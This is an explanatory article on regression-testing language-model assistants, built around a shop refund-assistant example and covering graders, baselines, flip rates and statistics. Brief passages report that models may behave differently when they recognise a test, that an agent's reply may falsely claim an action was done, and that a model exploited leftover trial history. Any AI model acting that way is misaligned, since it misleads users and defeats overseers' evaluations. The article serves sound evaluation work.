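# Regression testing of language-model behaviour: what repeated observation predicts and what it cannot guarantee

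## Two reasons for testing a model's behaviour

A language model is a program that continues text. Given a conversation, it produces the next reply. Companies build products by adding instructions, tools and other software around a model, and they keep changing both the model and these additions after customers start using the product. Regression testing means rerunning the same test inputs after a change, or after some time has passed, and comparing the results with earlier ones. The term comes from software engineering, where a regression is the loss of something that used to work.

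People who run a language model also test it to find out what it does in situations nobody has tried. In this kind of testing, called exploratory evaluation, nobody fixes an expected result in advance. A regression test is a repeated test whose expected result is that the behaviour matches the earlier record.

Suppose a shop uses a language model as a support assistant. The assistant can look up orders and pay refunds through a tool, but the shop requires it to refuse any refund above $100 and pass the customer to staff. Before each change goes live, the shop wants to know whether the assistant still keeps to the limit. It also wants to know what the assistant does in cases the shop has no rule for yet, such as a customer asking for two $80 refunds on the same order.

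### Behaviour as a rate

A conventional program would enforce the limit with a line of code that compares the amount with 100, and it would give the same answer for the same amount every time. A language model instead computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The software around it draws one token according to those probabilities, and the cycle repeats until the reply is complete. Two customers who type the same sentence can therefore get different replies. If the assistant refuses a certain $140 request in 98 of 100 attempts, it is more accurate to say that it refuses 98% of the time than to say that it refuses or pays.

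Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (January 2026) makes the same point about agents, which are models that call tools over several turns. Each test case has its own success rate, perhaps 90% on one and 50% on another. An agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 0.42).

The rate also depends on the inputs. Suppose the assistant refuses a plain request for $140 every time, an angry one 98% of the time, and one that cites an earlier promise by staff 60% of the time. Over equal numbers of each, it refuses (100 + 98 + 60) / 3 = 86%. If 50% of real customers' requests are plain, 49% are angry and 1% cite a promise, the same assistant refuses 98.6%. Even if an operator switches off the random draw, so that the software always takes the most probable token, the refusal rate still depends on how customers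 word their requests.

A behavioural property is something a model does or avoids doing. The tester states it clearly enough for someone to judge whether an output meets it, and measures it as a rate over a stated set of inputs. For example, "The assistant pays no refund above $100, over these 200 requests" is a behavioural property, but "The assistant is careful with money" is not, because it is too vague to judge and doesn't specify the inputs.

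The shop tests a configuration, which is everything that determines how the deployed system responds: the model version, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions before every conversation), the tools, the sampling settings and the serving software. Changing any of these changes the configuration, even when the model stays the same.

A trial is one run of one test case. A grader is the rule, program, model or person that decides whether an output shows the property. Anthropic's guide sketches graders for a refund case much like this one. A program checks that the agent verified the customer's identity and that the refund call was for 100 or less, while a second language model judges whether the reply was sympathetic and clear. An agent's reply may not match what it did. In another of Anthropic's examples, a flight-booking agent may tell the customer that the flight is booked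 when the database holds no reservation. The refund assistant could politely refuse a refund in its reply even though the ledger shows that it paid $140, and a grader that read only the reply would pass it.

A baseline is the recorded result of an earlier configuration, such as 198 refusals in 200 trials last month, that the tester compares with a new result. The comparison assumes that test conditions resemble real use. Evaluation awareness, which occurs when a model recognises or reasons about the fact that someone is testing it, can make that assumption false. If every test order belongs to "Jane Test" and has the number 12345, the model may respond to those cues, and its refusal rate with customers may then differ from the recorded rate.

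### Origins in software engineering and statistics

The case for repeating old tests is at least fifty years old. Brooks (1975), who had managed IBM's OS/360 operating system project, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* that fixing one defect has a 20 to 50 percent chance of introducing another. He gave no counts to support the range, so it is best read as an experienced manager's estimate. He explained that a defect looks local but often has effects across the whole system. A quick repair fixes what is visible and misses the rest, and the person making it is often a junior who did not write the code. In theory, then, programmers must rerun all the earlier test cases after each fix. Brooks called this regression testing, said that practice must come close to the theory, and added that it is "very costly".

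InformIT's *Source Code Control for Software Maintenance* describes how such a bank grows. When a user finds an error, a programmer writes a test that reproduces it, fixes the fault and runs the test again to check the fix. That test then runs at every change, so many regression tests come from old bugs. The shop's suite could grow in the same way, with each improper refund becoming a test case. Brooks's worry seems, if anything, to apply more strongly here. A sentence that someone adds to the system prompt to make refusals warmer might also make them rarer, and nobody can find that side effect by reading the sentence.

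Exploratory testing developed in opposition to tests of this sort. Bach's *History of Definitions of ET* (2015) traces the first known use of the term to Cem Kaner's 1988 book *Testing Computer Software*, parts of which Kaner had written in 1983. At first the term meant little more than quick tests and whatever came to mind. By 1995 Bach was defining it as learning, planning and testing at the same time.

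Kaner (2006), in *The Nature of Exploratory Testing*, argued against relying on scripts. A script specifies the operations, the expected results and the comparisons to make, and therefore also "the bugs the tester should miss". Kaner thought scripts made sense in a factory, where the design is fixed and the same well-understood errors recur from one copy to the next. A software fault is a design fault that affects every copy, and repeatedly looking for the same fault will not find new ones.

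Kaner's example was an office telephone system from 1984. Each phone could hold ten calls, every held call added a record to a stack, and the programmers had left room for twenty. All the individual functions worked, and the testers had covered every line and branch of the code. Then a stockbroker trying out the system reported that phones crashed at random, more often at busy times. An undiscovered error could overfill the stack, but nobody in the laboratory could get past ten calls without already knowing about the error. The company later built a simulator that fed long chains of random events to the system's 100 phones, and it exposed many more bugs. Kaner counted this as exploratory testing, even though a machine did the work, because nobody had listed the failures beforehand.

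Statisticians and psychologists had been making a similar distinction. Tukey (1980), in *Styles of data analysis, and their implications for statistical computing*, compared exploratory data analysis to detective work. Good exploratory tools turn up many clues, some of them misleading. He defined confirmatory analysis as assessing uncertainty in data that nobody has explored, usually with an analysis already chosen through earlier exploration of similar data, a theory or a careful plan. The same calculation can therefore be confirmatory on new data but not on data already explored. If the shop's staff read 500 conversations and notice that the assistant seems to pay more when customers mention a funeral, they have a clue, but they cannot confirm it by counting the funerals in the same 500 conversations.

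Tukey regarded exploration as no less important than confirmation. He wrote in *We Need Both Exploratory and Confirmatory* (1980) that the heart of exploration is a willingness to look for what can be seen, "whether or not anticipated".

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had been stricter in 1956. He argued that a researcher who explores finds accidental patterns in the material as well as real ones. De Groot's *The meaning of "significance" for different types of research* (English translation 2014) allows statistical tests in exploratory work only if the researcher realises that they "do not have evidential impact". Accidental findings become more likely as researchers try more things. If the staff try 20 harmless phrases on the assistant, and each has an independent 5% chance of producing a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. De Groot's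 remedy was to formulate hypotheses precisely and register the details of the procedure in advance, which Zwaan's *Back to the Future* (2014) quotes with approval.

Not everyone accepts the division. Gelman (2025), in *"Exploratory data analysis" and "confirmatory data analysis" are the same thing*, argues that graphs and significance tests are both ways of checking a statistical model and go together. Among software testers, Kaner similarly came to think that any test technique can serve exploration, and Bach's firm dropped the term "exploratory testing" in 2015 because it considered all testing exploratory to some degree. These objections count against a division by technique. They apply less to a division by what the tester had committed to before looking, which is the division that matters for de Groot's argument.

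### Capability evals and regression evals

Developers of language models often sort their tests in another way. Anthropic's guide separates capability evals (evaluations), which measure what an agent can do well, from regression evals, which measure whether it still handles the tasks it used to handle. A capability eval should start with a low pass rate, so that the team has something to improve, while a regression eval should pass nearly 100% of the time, so that any decline is a warning. Once an agent does well on a capability eval, the team can move its tasks into the regression suite.

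Capability evals don't have to test exploratory behaviour, because Anthropic's categories concern what a team wants from a score. A team may want a score to rise and still know quite well what it will be tomorrow. Suppose the shop writes 50 cases in which the assistant must sort out a partial refund, a voucher and a parcel lost in the post, all in one conversation. The assistant solved 3 of them last week and nothing has changed since. This is a capability eval by Anthropic's definition, and the shop can predict with some confidence that the next result will be near 3. Anthropic recommends writing evals for planned abilities before agents have them, so the team expects most of the trials to fail.

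Regression tests can also produce unexpected results. The refund suite might score 198 or more out of 200 for a year, then drop to 171 after a model upgrade. The behaviour can also change while the score holds steady. For example, the assistant might decline to refund $140 but pay $70 twice. A grader that checks each payment against the limit would pass that trial, and only someone who read the conversation would notice the problem. Anthropic reports a real case in which the grader made the opposite error. Its model Claude Opus 4.5 was working on a flight-booking problem in τ2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, and found a loophole in the airline's policy. It failed the test as written, though Anthropic considered its solution better for the customer.

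Predicted behaviour therefore needs a definition that does not mention the purpose of the test. It is behaviour whose rate or outcome someone wrote down before the test ran. De Groot's reason for writing it down beforehand is that, once the result is known, almost any outcome can seem like the one everybody expected.

### The information in a test

How much can a tester learn from a result that they already expect? Claude Shannon's information theory, which dates from 1948, gives a measure. An outcome to which the tester assigned probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of information, so that the less likely an outcome seemed, the more bits it carries. The average for a test that can only pass or fail weights each outcome by its probability:

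H = p × log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) × log₂(1/(1 − p))

where p is now the tester's probability of a pass. With p = 0.99, a pass carries 0.0145 bits and a failure 6.64 bits. The average is 0.99 × 0.0145 + 0.01 × 6.64 ≈ 0.08 bits. An even bet yields 1 bit whichever way it falls.

| Expected chance of a pass | Bits from a pass | Bits from a failure | Average bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
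| 0.8 | 0.32 | 2.32 | 0.72 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 3.32 | 0.47 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 6.64 | 0.08 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 9.97 | 0.01 |

A regression test is informative mainly when it fails. Twelve tests that each have a 0.99 chance of passing yield, on average, about as much information as one test with an even chance of passing. This seems a good reason to spend the money on new tests instead, as testers have argued. The website of Satisfice, Bach's firm, compares repeating a test to crossing a minefield by the same path every time, which avoids the mines instead of finding them. On this view, testing is sampling, and a varied sample is better than a small one repeated many times. Microsoft's *The Minefield Myth (Part 1)* objects that people who spread the analogy tend to play down the value of regression testing.

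The objection seems right for a system that changes. Each new configuration may introduce new failures, so last month's passes are weaker evidence of how the system behaves now. The 0.99 in the calculation suits a tester who has no particular reason to expect trouble. Someone who has just rewritten the system prompt should use a lower figure. If the rewrite had a 20% chance of breaking something, which is Brooks's lower estimate, and the suite could catch whatever it broke, running the whole suite would yield 0.72 bits. The outcome is also less certain when there are many tests. If 100 tests each have an independent 0.99 chance of passing, they all pass only 37% of the time. In practice a clean run is likelier than that, because one bad instruction can break many cases at once and failures therefore tend to cluster.

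Measuring a test's value in bits also ignores the money at stake. Suppose a run of the refund suite costs $2, and a broken limit costs the shop $5,000 before anyone notices. If each run has a 1% chance of catching such a break, it saves $50 on average, even though 99 runs in 100 find nothing. An exploratory session might yield far more information, but about matters that cost the shop nothing. A sensible budget covers both, and a major reason to include regression tests is that rerunning them automatically is cheap.

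A failure provides 6.64 bits of information, but they don't show whether the assistant changed or the test is at fault. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce published research results. An Anthropic researcher looked into the failures and found problems with the test. One grader had rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…", some task descriptions were ambiguous, and some tasks involved chance, so their answers couldn't be reproduced exactly. After repairs to the test, and with a less restrictive harness (the software that runs the model as an agent), the same model scored 95%.

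## Building a regression test for a behaviour

To build a regression test, a team has to state a property, choose cases and a grader, record a baseline, and decide what counts as a failure. The order matters because the grader can only check the stated property, and a failure threshold means little without a baseline.

### Stating the property

The shop's rule is that the assistant pays no refund above $100. Staff who judge real conversations by that rule will soon disagree about cases such as two $80 refunds on one order. Anthropic recommends writing each test case so that two experts would independently reach the same verdict. The shop therefore decides that the limit applies to the whole order and writes: "Over these cases, the refunds recorded against one order total no more than $100."

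The wording must also specify whether a value exactly at the limit is acceptable. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, once had benchmark tasks that asked agents to reach a stated score but graded them on whether they exceeded it. Anthropic reports that models which followed the instructions scored lower than models which ignored the stated goal. The shop would repeat this mistake if its system prompt allowed refunds of exactly $100 and its grader rejected them.

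The test also needs separate scores for whether the assistant passes the customer to staff when a request exceeds the limit and whether it pays valid requests. *ReCatcher* (2025), a framework for regression-testing models that write Python, likewise scores correctness, code quality and speed separately. It found that GPT-4o handled missing imports worse than the older GPT-3.5-turbo, a decline that a developer using a single score for "good code" could easily have missed.

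### Choosing the cases

Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 cases from real failures, because early changes to an agent tend to have effects large enough to detect with a small set. The shop already has 200 requests for more than $100, but the right answer to all of them is to refuse, so an assistant that refused every customer would score 200 out of 200.

The shop also needs cases where refusing is wrong. Anthropic had a similar problem with web search in its Claude app, because a team that only tests whether the model searches when it should may end up with a model that searches for almost everything. Its tests therefore included questions that need a search, such as the weather, and questions that don't, such as who founded Apple.

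In 2023, three researchers at Stanford and Berkeley asked the March and June versions of GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. All 500 were prime, so the test could not distinguish an ability to identify primes from a tendency to answer "yes". Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that the March version was right 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%. The results led to a dispute, with many readers concluding that GPT-4 had got much worse.

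Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, tested GPT-4 on 500 composite numbers instead of primes, each the product of two primes above 30. The March version almost always answered that the number was prime, and the June version almost always answered that it was composite. They concluded that neither version could test for primes and that only the default guess had changed. A test set containing only primes cannot distinguish a model that has lost the ability from one that has switched its default guess to "composite", because both give the same wrong answers.

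In a revised version of *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) tested GPT-4 on 500 primes and 500 composites. The March version scored 84.0% and the June version 51.1%, little better than the 50% expected from random guessing. The June version classified 499 of the composites and 488 of the primes as composite, so it identified only 12 primes correctly.

The March score of 84% depends on which composites Chen and colleagues chose, so it may not show real ability. They drew theirs at random from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two thirds of those are even or end in 5. A program that looked only at the last digit, calling those numbers composite and the rest prime, would get all 500 primes and about 337 of the 500 composites right, which is also 84%. Narayanan and Kapoor had removed such easy numbers. The matching scores don't prove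 that GPT-4 used the last digit. Chen and colleagues read its working for eight numbers and found the logic mostly sound, but Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the model tended to list the possible divisors without dividing by them.

GPT-4's behaviour had still changed. The June version did not follow an instruction to reason step by step, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. On a counting task in the revised paper, its accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2%, and it tended to answer 0 or 1 regardless of the question. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that a change like this can break a product even if the underlying ability remains. A regression test would have been correct to flag the June version, but the results on prime numbers alone were not evidence that the model had lost an ability.

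The shop adds 100 requests for $100 or less that the assistant should pay. These shouldn't be easy to tell apart from the requests it should refuse. If every valid request were a polite one for $10 and every invalid one an angry demand for $500, an assistant could pass by reacting to tone. The shop therefore includes angry customers who are owed $95 and polite ones who want $105.

### Choosing a grader

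The simplest way to check software is to save its output and compare later output with it character by character. *GenAIOps for GenAI Model-Agility* (2025) questions whether that suits language models, because the same prompt never gets exactly the same answer twice. For example, an assistant asked for a $140 refund might reply one month, "I can't refund $140 myself, so I've passed this to a colleague." The next month it might reply, "That's more than I'm able to pay back. A colleague will contact you today." Both replies are fine, but an exact comparison would fail the second. Counting shared words is no better, because "I can refund $140" and "I can't refund $140" have opposite meanings but differ by only one word.

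*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes correctness for agents as "distributional rather than point-valued". Many different responses are acceptable, so the tester has to specify what they have in common.

An assertion is a check that every acceptable outcome must pass. After each trial, a program adds up the refunds recorded against the order and fails the trial if the total exceeds $100. Another program checks that a handover ticket exists when the customer asked for too much. In property-based testing, a program also generates the inputs, such as 1,000 orders with random amounts between $1 and $300, and applies the same assertions to all of them. The shop should save these orders and reuse them next month, because a different score might otherwise come from different orders instead of a change in the assistant.

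Assertions can cover only the result or also the steps that led to it. Anthropic advises grading what an agent produced, because agents often find valid routes that the test's designers did not foresee. Huo and colleagues put more weight on the trajectory, the record of the agent's reasoning, tool calls and observations, because many failures are visible only there. Suppose the assistant tries to issue a $140 refund and the payment system blocks it. The ledger looks correct, but the same attempt will cost the shop money if someone later removes the block. It seems sensible to check every refund call against the limit but not to check the order of the other steps.

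A **metamorphic relation** states how the responses to two inputs should be related. It is useful when the tester doesn't know the right response to either input. For example, changing a customer's name should not change the decision, and raising a request from $140 to $240 should not turn a refusal into a payment. "Is 17077 prime?" and "Is 17077 composite?" must get opposite answers, so a model that says "no" to both fails, and the tester doesn't have to work out whether 17077 is prime.

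An assistant that refuses everybody satisfies both refund relations, so they cannot detect blanket refusal. Random sampling can also produce mismatches when nothing is wrong. If the assistant refuses each of two equivalent requests 98% of the time, independently, its decisions will differ in 2 × 0.98 × 0.02 ≈ 3.9% of pairs. The shop should therefore compare refusal rates over many pairs rather than fail the assistant for one mismatch.

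When a second language model grades qualities such as clarity or kindness, Anthropic recommends grading each quality in a separate call, regularly comparing the model's grades with human experts' verdicts, and allowing the model to answer "Unknown".

A change in a model grader's error rate can look like a change in the assistant. Suppose 2% of the assistant's replies are unclear. The grader catches 90% of those but also wrongly fails 5% of the clear ones, so the reported rate of unclear replies is 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.7%. The provider then updates the grader's model, and the new version still catches 90% of unclear replies but wrongly fails only 1% of clear ones. The reported rate drops to 2.8%, even though the assistant has not changed.

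Kaplan (2026) argues in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that a grader's biases cancel in a before-and-after comparison if they stay the same, unless the change falls entirely within the grader's blind spots. In the example they cancel only partly. The old grader would show a real rise from 2% to 6% unclear replies as a rise from 6.7% to 10.1%, or 3.4 points instead of 4. But an unchanged assistant would still appear unchanged on average, which is what a regression test needs most.

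Upgrading the grader removes that protection. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested newer versions of the models that grade search results for relevance. The newer versions lost some of the earlier ones' abilities, so swapping them in directly was unsafe. Major overhauls could disrupt the grading severely, while minor updates often disrupted it less. In nearly all the model families, the changes hurt a grading prompt with a detailed rubric more than a simpler one.

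### The CORE-Bench correction

The maintainers of CORE-Bench report in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 95% without any change to the model. Replacing their own harness, CORE-Agent, with Anthropic's Claude Code raised the score to 78%. Regrading eight tasks by hand and removing one that relied on a dead link raised it to 95%.

The maintainers had run each task three times and accepted any answer inside a 95% prediction interval, the range in which another run should usually fall. When the three runs agreed exactly, the interval shrank to a single point, and the grader rejected correct answers over tiny numerical differences. Nobody noticed this grading fault while the best agents scored around 20%. More capable agents reached more of these cases, and they also solved some tasks by valid methods that the maintainers had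 not expected.

The harness had an even stranger effect. These are the scores with the original grading, from the benchmark's leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*:

| Model | With CORE-Agent | With Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

A team that upgraded from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 would have recorded a fall of 9 points with CORE-Agent and a rise of 36 points with Claude Code. The maintainers were unsure why, but suggested that the newer models might be better tuned to Claude Code or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions had begun to hinder capable models. In either case, the 9-point fall would not have been good evidence that the new model was worse at the task.

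### Recording the baseline

The shop runs its 300 cases on the current configuration and saves the results. The record should include every conversation, the ledger entries, the verdicts, the full configuration, and the versions of the harness and the grader, because a score of "198 of 200" alone is not enough to work with later. Each trial needs to start from a clean environment. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version-control history left by earlier trials.

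The amount of reasoning before an answer is another setting to record. Kaplan fine-tuned a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model's answers were indistinguishable from those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three quarters of the training data was harmful. With reasoning off, the same model's answers got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. A baseline recorded with reasoning on would therefore not describe the model's behaviour after an operator turned reasoning off to save money.

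The shop benefits from saving conversations because the old model may later be unavailable. *When the Model Retires* (2026) studied open-source applications and found that, in about 80% of real migrations, developers replaced a retired model only after it had stopped responding, when they could no longer produce a baseline. Saved conversations also let the shop run a new grader on the old outputs to see how much of a change in score is due to the grader.

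### Single cases, slices and the overall score

In conventional software, one failing test usually indicates a fault. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, studied whether that standard could work for language models. They had five models from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family, released between March 2022 and September 2023, label texts as toxic or non-toxic. The texts came from two datasets, one of 1,000 comments from the Civil Comments platform and one of 174 GitHub discussions. They wrote four prompts: a bare instruction, the same instruction placed after the text, a detailed description of toxicity, and an instruction with two worked examples. They counted every pair of an older and a newer model as an update, which gave 10 updates and 80 combinations of update, prompt and dataset.

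Accuracy fell in 47 of the 80 combinations (58.8%), and by more than 5 points in 33 of them. The effect varied widely with the dataset and the prompt. Moving from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003 lowered accuracy by an average of 16.8 points on the GitHub discussions but raised it by 11.8 on Civil Comments. Another update lowered accuracy on Civil Comments by 9.6 points with the bare instruction but raised it with the prompt that included examples. A team that tests a new model with someone else's prompt therefore learns little about its own assistant.

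The Civil Comments results have a weakness like the one in the primes test. Only 41 of the 1,000 comments were toxic, so a program that always answered "non-toxic" would score 95.9%. The best score for any model with any prompt was 93.8%. Many of the changes in accuracy could reflect a model becoming more or less ready to say "toxic". However, Ma and colleagues reported similar results for F1, a score that balances missed toxic comments against false alarms.

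They also followed individual predictions and found that 10.9% went from right to wrong after an update. Even when the overall result improved, at least one such negative flip occurred 87.9% of the time. At a rate of 10.9%, an update would produce about 33 failures in the shop's 300 cases, and treating each as a fault would be impractical.

Ma and colleagues ran each input 20 times with random sampling to check whether flips occurred only where the model was already uncertain. They found that 63.8% of the regressions fell on inputs where all 20 samples had agreed, although average uncertainty was higher on inputs that flipped. Both results are possible if most inputs are unanimous. Suppose 70 of 900 unanimous inputs regress, along with 40 of 100 uncertain ones. The unanimous inputs account for 70 of the 110 regressions, or about 64%, even though an uncertain input is about five times as likely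 to regress.

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested whether a model's confidence predicts which questions it will start getting wrong after an update. They used open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and compared pairs of questions that the old model had answered correctly, where the new model got only one wrong. On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro, the old model had been less confident about the question the new model got wrong in 74% to 84% of pairs, depending on the update. On the programming benchmark HumanEval, the range was 44% to 64%, where 50% is chance. Testing only the cases where the old model was uncertain might work for multiple-choice questions, but it looks unsafe for longer outputs.

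Ma and colleagues concluded that testers should work with slices, which are subsets of cases that share a meaningful feature. A slice-level test fails when the slice's score changes by more than a set threshold. Toxic discussions made up 42.5% of the GitHub dataset but accounted for 90% of the regressions. Regressions were especially common in toxic discussions where the insults were severe, targeted code or arose from politics. The evidence for these finer slices is thin, since only 74 discussions were toxic and about a fifth of those targeted code.

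In a preliminary run over seven kinds of behaviour, Kaplan found that the overall score did not change, although self-interest and acceptance of human oversight clearly shifted. He had picked out those two after seeing the results, so he wrote new questions for them before measuring again. A team that discovers a weak area by reading its model's failures should also write new questions for that area before measuring it again.

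Current commercial models can still get worse on some cases while improving overall. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) ran 900 benchmark questions 50 times each on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They counted a question as reliably regressed if its pass rate fell by at least 20 points and the fall was statistically significant. In all nine combinations of update and benchmark, some questions reliably improved and others reliably regressed. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the score on a set of hard mathematics problems rose by 7.3 points, while 6% of the problems regressed. In the six combinations where the average score rose, 4.4% to 8.3% of questions regressed.

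These shares aren't directly comparable with the earlier 10.9%, which came from different tasks and one output per input. Xu and Wu also chose benchmarks on which the models still had room to change, so the shares on easier tasks may well be lower. Their results nevertheless extend the 2024 finding to much stronger models, and their repeated sampling rules out most of the noise.

### Setting the threshold

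The shop divides its 300 cases into four slices and reruns them after a model upgrade:

| Slice | Cases | Baseline passes | New passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large refund, polite customer | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| One large refund, angry customer | 80 | 79 | 80 |
| Several small refunds on one order | 40 | 39 | 31 |
| Valid request, should be paid | 100 | 97 | 98 |
| All cases | 300 | 295 | 289 |

The overall score has fallen from 98.3% to 96.3%, but the score on the third slice has fallen from 97.5% to 77.5%. If the shop had required only an overall score of 95%, the upgrade would have gone live, and customers could have collected more than the limit by taking it in instalments.

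Huo and colleagues note that teams testing agents have no accepted standard for thresholds and rely on project-specific judgements. The shop can base its own thresholds on how serious each kind of error is. It might block an upgrade if any slice falls by more than 10 points, or if a single trial pays out more than $500. It can tolerate more variation in valid requests, since customers the assistant wrongly refuses can still reach the staff. Small slices give noisy rates, so a tight limit on a slice of 40 cases will produce false alarms unless the shop runs each case several times.

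The result also depends on how strict the grading is. On a benchmark of exact instructions, Xu and Wu found that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 under strict grading, but only 0.04 points below when the grader ignored differences in surface format. The strict result should decide whether to upgrade if another program reads the assistant's output and crashes on a stray heading, but the lenient result is closer to what users will experience if only people read it.

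A team should set its thresholds and the number of trials before it runs the test. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes how Tursio, a software company, moves to a new model. Its engineers run a set of test tasks, rewrite the prompts for those that fail, and repeat until all of them pass. They then run regression tests on the existing workload and add to the test tasks if anything fails. Tursio's first migration took a couple of months, and this procedure cut the time to a couple of weeks. But when outputs are random, repeating a test until it passes can hide a failure. A case that passes 70% of the time has a 1 − 0.3³ = 97.3% chance of passing at least once in three attempts, even if rewriting the prompts has no effect on it.

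## Deciding whether the behaviour has changed

In the shop's last run, passes fell from 39 to 31 on the slice with several small refunds and rose from 97 to 98 on the valid requests. The drop looks like a real decline, and the rise looks like noise. To tell a real change from noise with any confidence, the shop needs to know how much its scores vary between runs when nothing has changed.

### Why identical runs differ

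Most of the variation comes from the random draw of each token. An operator can switch off this randomness by setting the temperature, which controls how random the draw is, to zero. In practice, the output for the same input often still varies.

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) traces the remaining variation to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,234, which it rounds to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives the same result. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,230, it gets 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240.

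The rounding can change with the number of other requests the server is handling, because the server processes requests in batches and its software splits up the sums differently for batches of different sizes. Other customers' text doesn't appear in the shop's reply. Another common explanation is that the many processors on a graphics chip finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines, an AI company, rejects this for language models, because the same multiplication on the same data gives exactly the same result 1,000 times in a row.

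A tiny rounding difference changes the reply only when two tokens are almost equally probable, but a long reply has many points where that can happen. Thinking Machines sent the open model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the software added numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the fixed order increased the running time from 26 to 42 seconds.

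A company that rents a model from a provider usually can't make reruns of a test identical. Even if it could, identical reruns would not show which cases were close to a different result.

### Comparing the old version with itself

The first step is therefore to run the old configuration twice on the same cases and count the flips.

In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) compared repeated runs of Meta's Llama-3.1 8B on 25,282 benchmark questions. With identical settings, 1.3% of the verdicts, or about 330, flipped between correct and incorrect. Changing the serving software, using one graphics chip instead of eight, or moving to an older type of chip flipped between 2.4% and 2.8%, although in theory none of these changes should affect the model's answers. The overall score moved by at most about 0.14 points, because the flips in the two directions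 nearly cancelled. The effect may be larger for models that reason at length before answering, for which the paper cites earlier work that found shifts of up to 9 points.

Random sampling adds more flips. A case that passes with probability p gives different verdicts in two runs with probability 2p(1 − p). Suppose 280 of the shop's 300 cases always pass and the other 20 pass 70% of the time. Two runs of an unchanged assistant will then differ on 20 × 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 8.4 cases on average, and about half of those will be negative flips. Four negative flips after an upgrade would therefore be normal, but thirty would be unusual.

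A high flip count means that the outputs have changed, though not necessarily for the worse. Kübler and colleagues also tested quantized models, which store numbers with fewer bits to save memory and time. One 8-bit version of Llama flipped 8.7% of the verdicts without losing accuracy. Another setup left the model unchanged but used 8-bit numbers in the attention calculation, which relates the tokens of a text to one another, and in the intermediate results stored for it. It flipped 9.0% of the verdicts and lost 0.79 points of accuracy. Kübler and colleagues argue that there is no natural harmless flip rate to test against, because that rate depends on the hardware and the serving software. Rerunning the old version and comparing the results gives a rate for one particular setup, as long as the reruns cover its ordinary variation, such as busy and quiet hours.

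### How many trials a comparison needs

A comparison can go wrong by flagging a fall that isn't there or by missing a real one. A team might accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and want 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a fall of a stated size. If the pass rate goes from p₁ to p₂, the number of trials needed for each version is approximately

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

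The two z values come from the normal curve. For a one-sided test at 5%, which looks only for a fall, z₁ is 1.645, and for 80% power z₂ is 0.842. Detecting a fall from 98% to 95% therefore takes

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.98 × 0.02 + 0.95 × 0.05) / 0.03² ≈ 461

or about 460 trials of the old version and as many of the new one.

| Fall from 98% to | Trials per version |
|---|---|
| 97% | about 3,010 |
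| 95% | about 460 |
| 93% | about 210 |
| 88% | about 80 |

The number of trials needed rises steeply for small falls because the formula divides by the square of the fall. With 300 trials per version, the shop would detect a fall from 98% to 95% only about 64% of the time. Anthropic suggests 20 to 50 cases for a young agent. Even with 50 cases, one trial per case would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall only if it were about 14 points or more.

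### Pairing the cases

The formula is meant for separate samples, but the shop gives both versions the same cases. A case that both versions pass or both fail doesn't help determine which is better. In 1947 the statistician Quinn McNemar published a test that uses only the cases where the verdicts differ.

Suppose that, of 1,000 cases, 40 go from pass to fail and 25 go from fail to pass. If the two versions are equally good, each of these 65 flips is as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. McNemar's statistic measures how lopsided the tosses are:

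(40 − 25)² / (40 + 25) = 225 / 65 ≈ 3.46

If the two versions were equally good, a value at least this large would turn up about 6% of the time (p ≈ 0.06), which just misses the usual 5% standard. If the old version had passed 800 cases and the new one 785, a test that ignored the pairing would have given p ≈ 0.41 for the same data.

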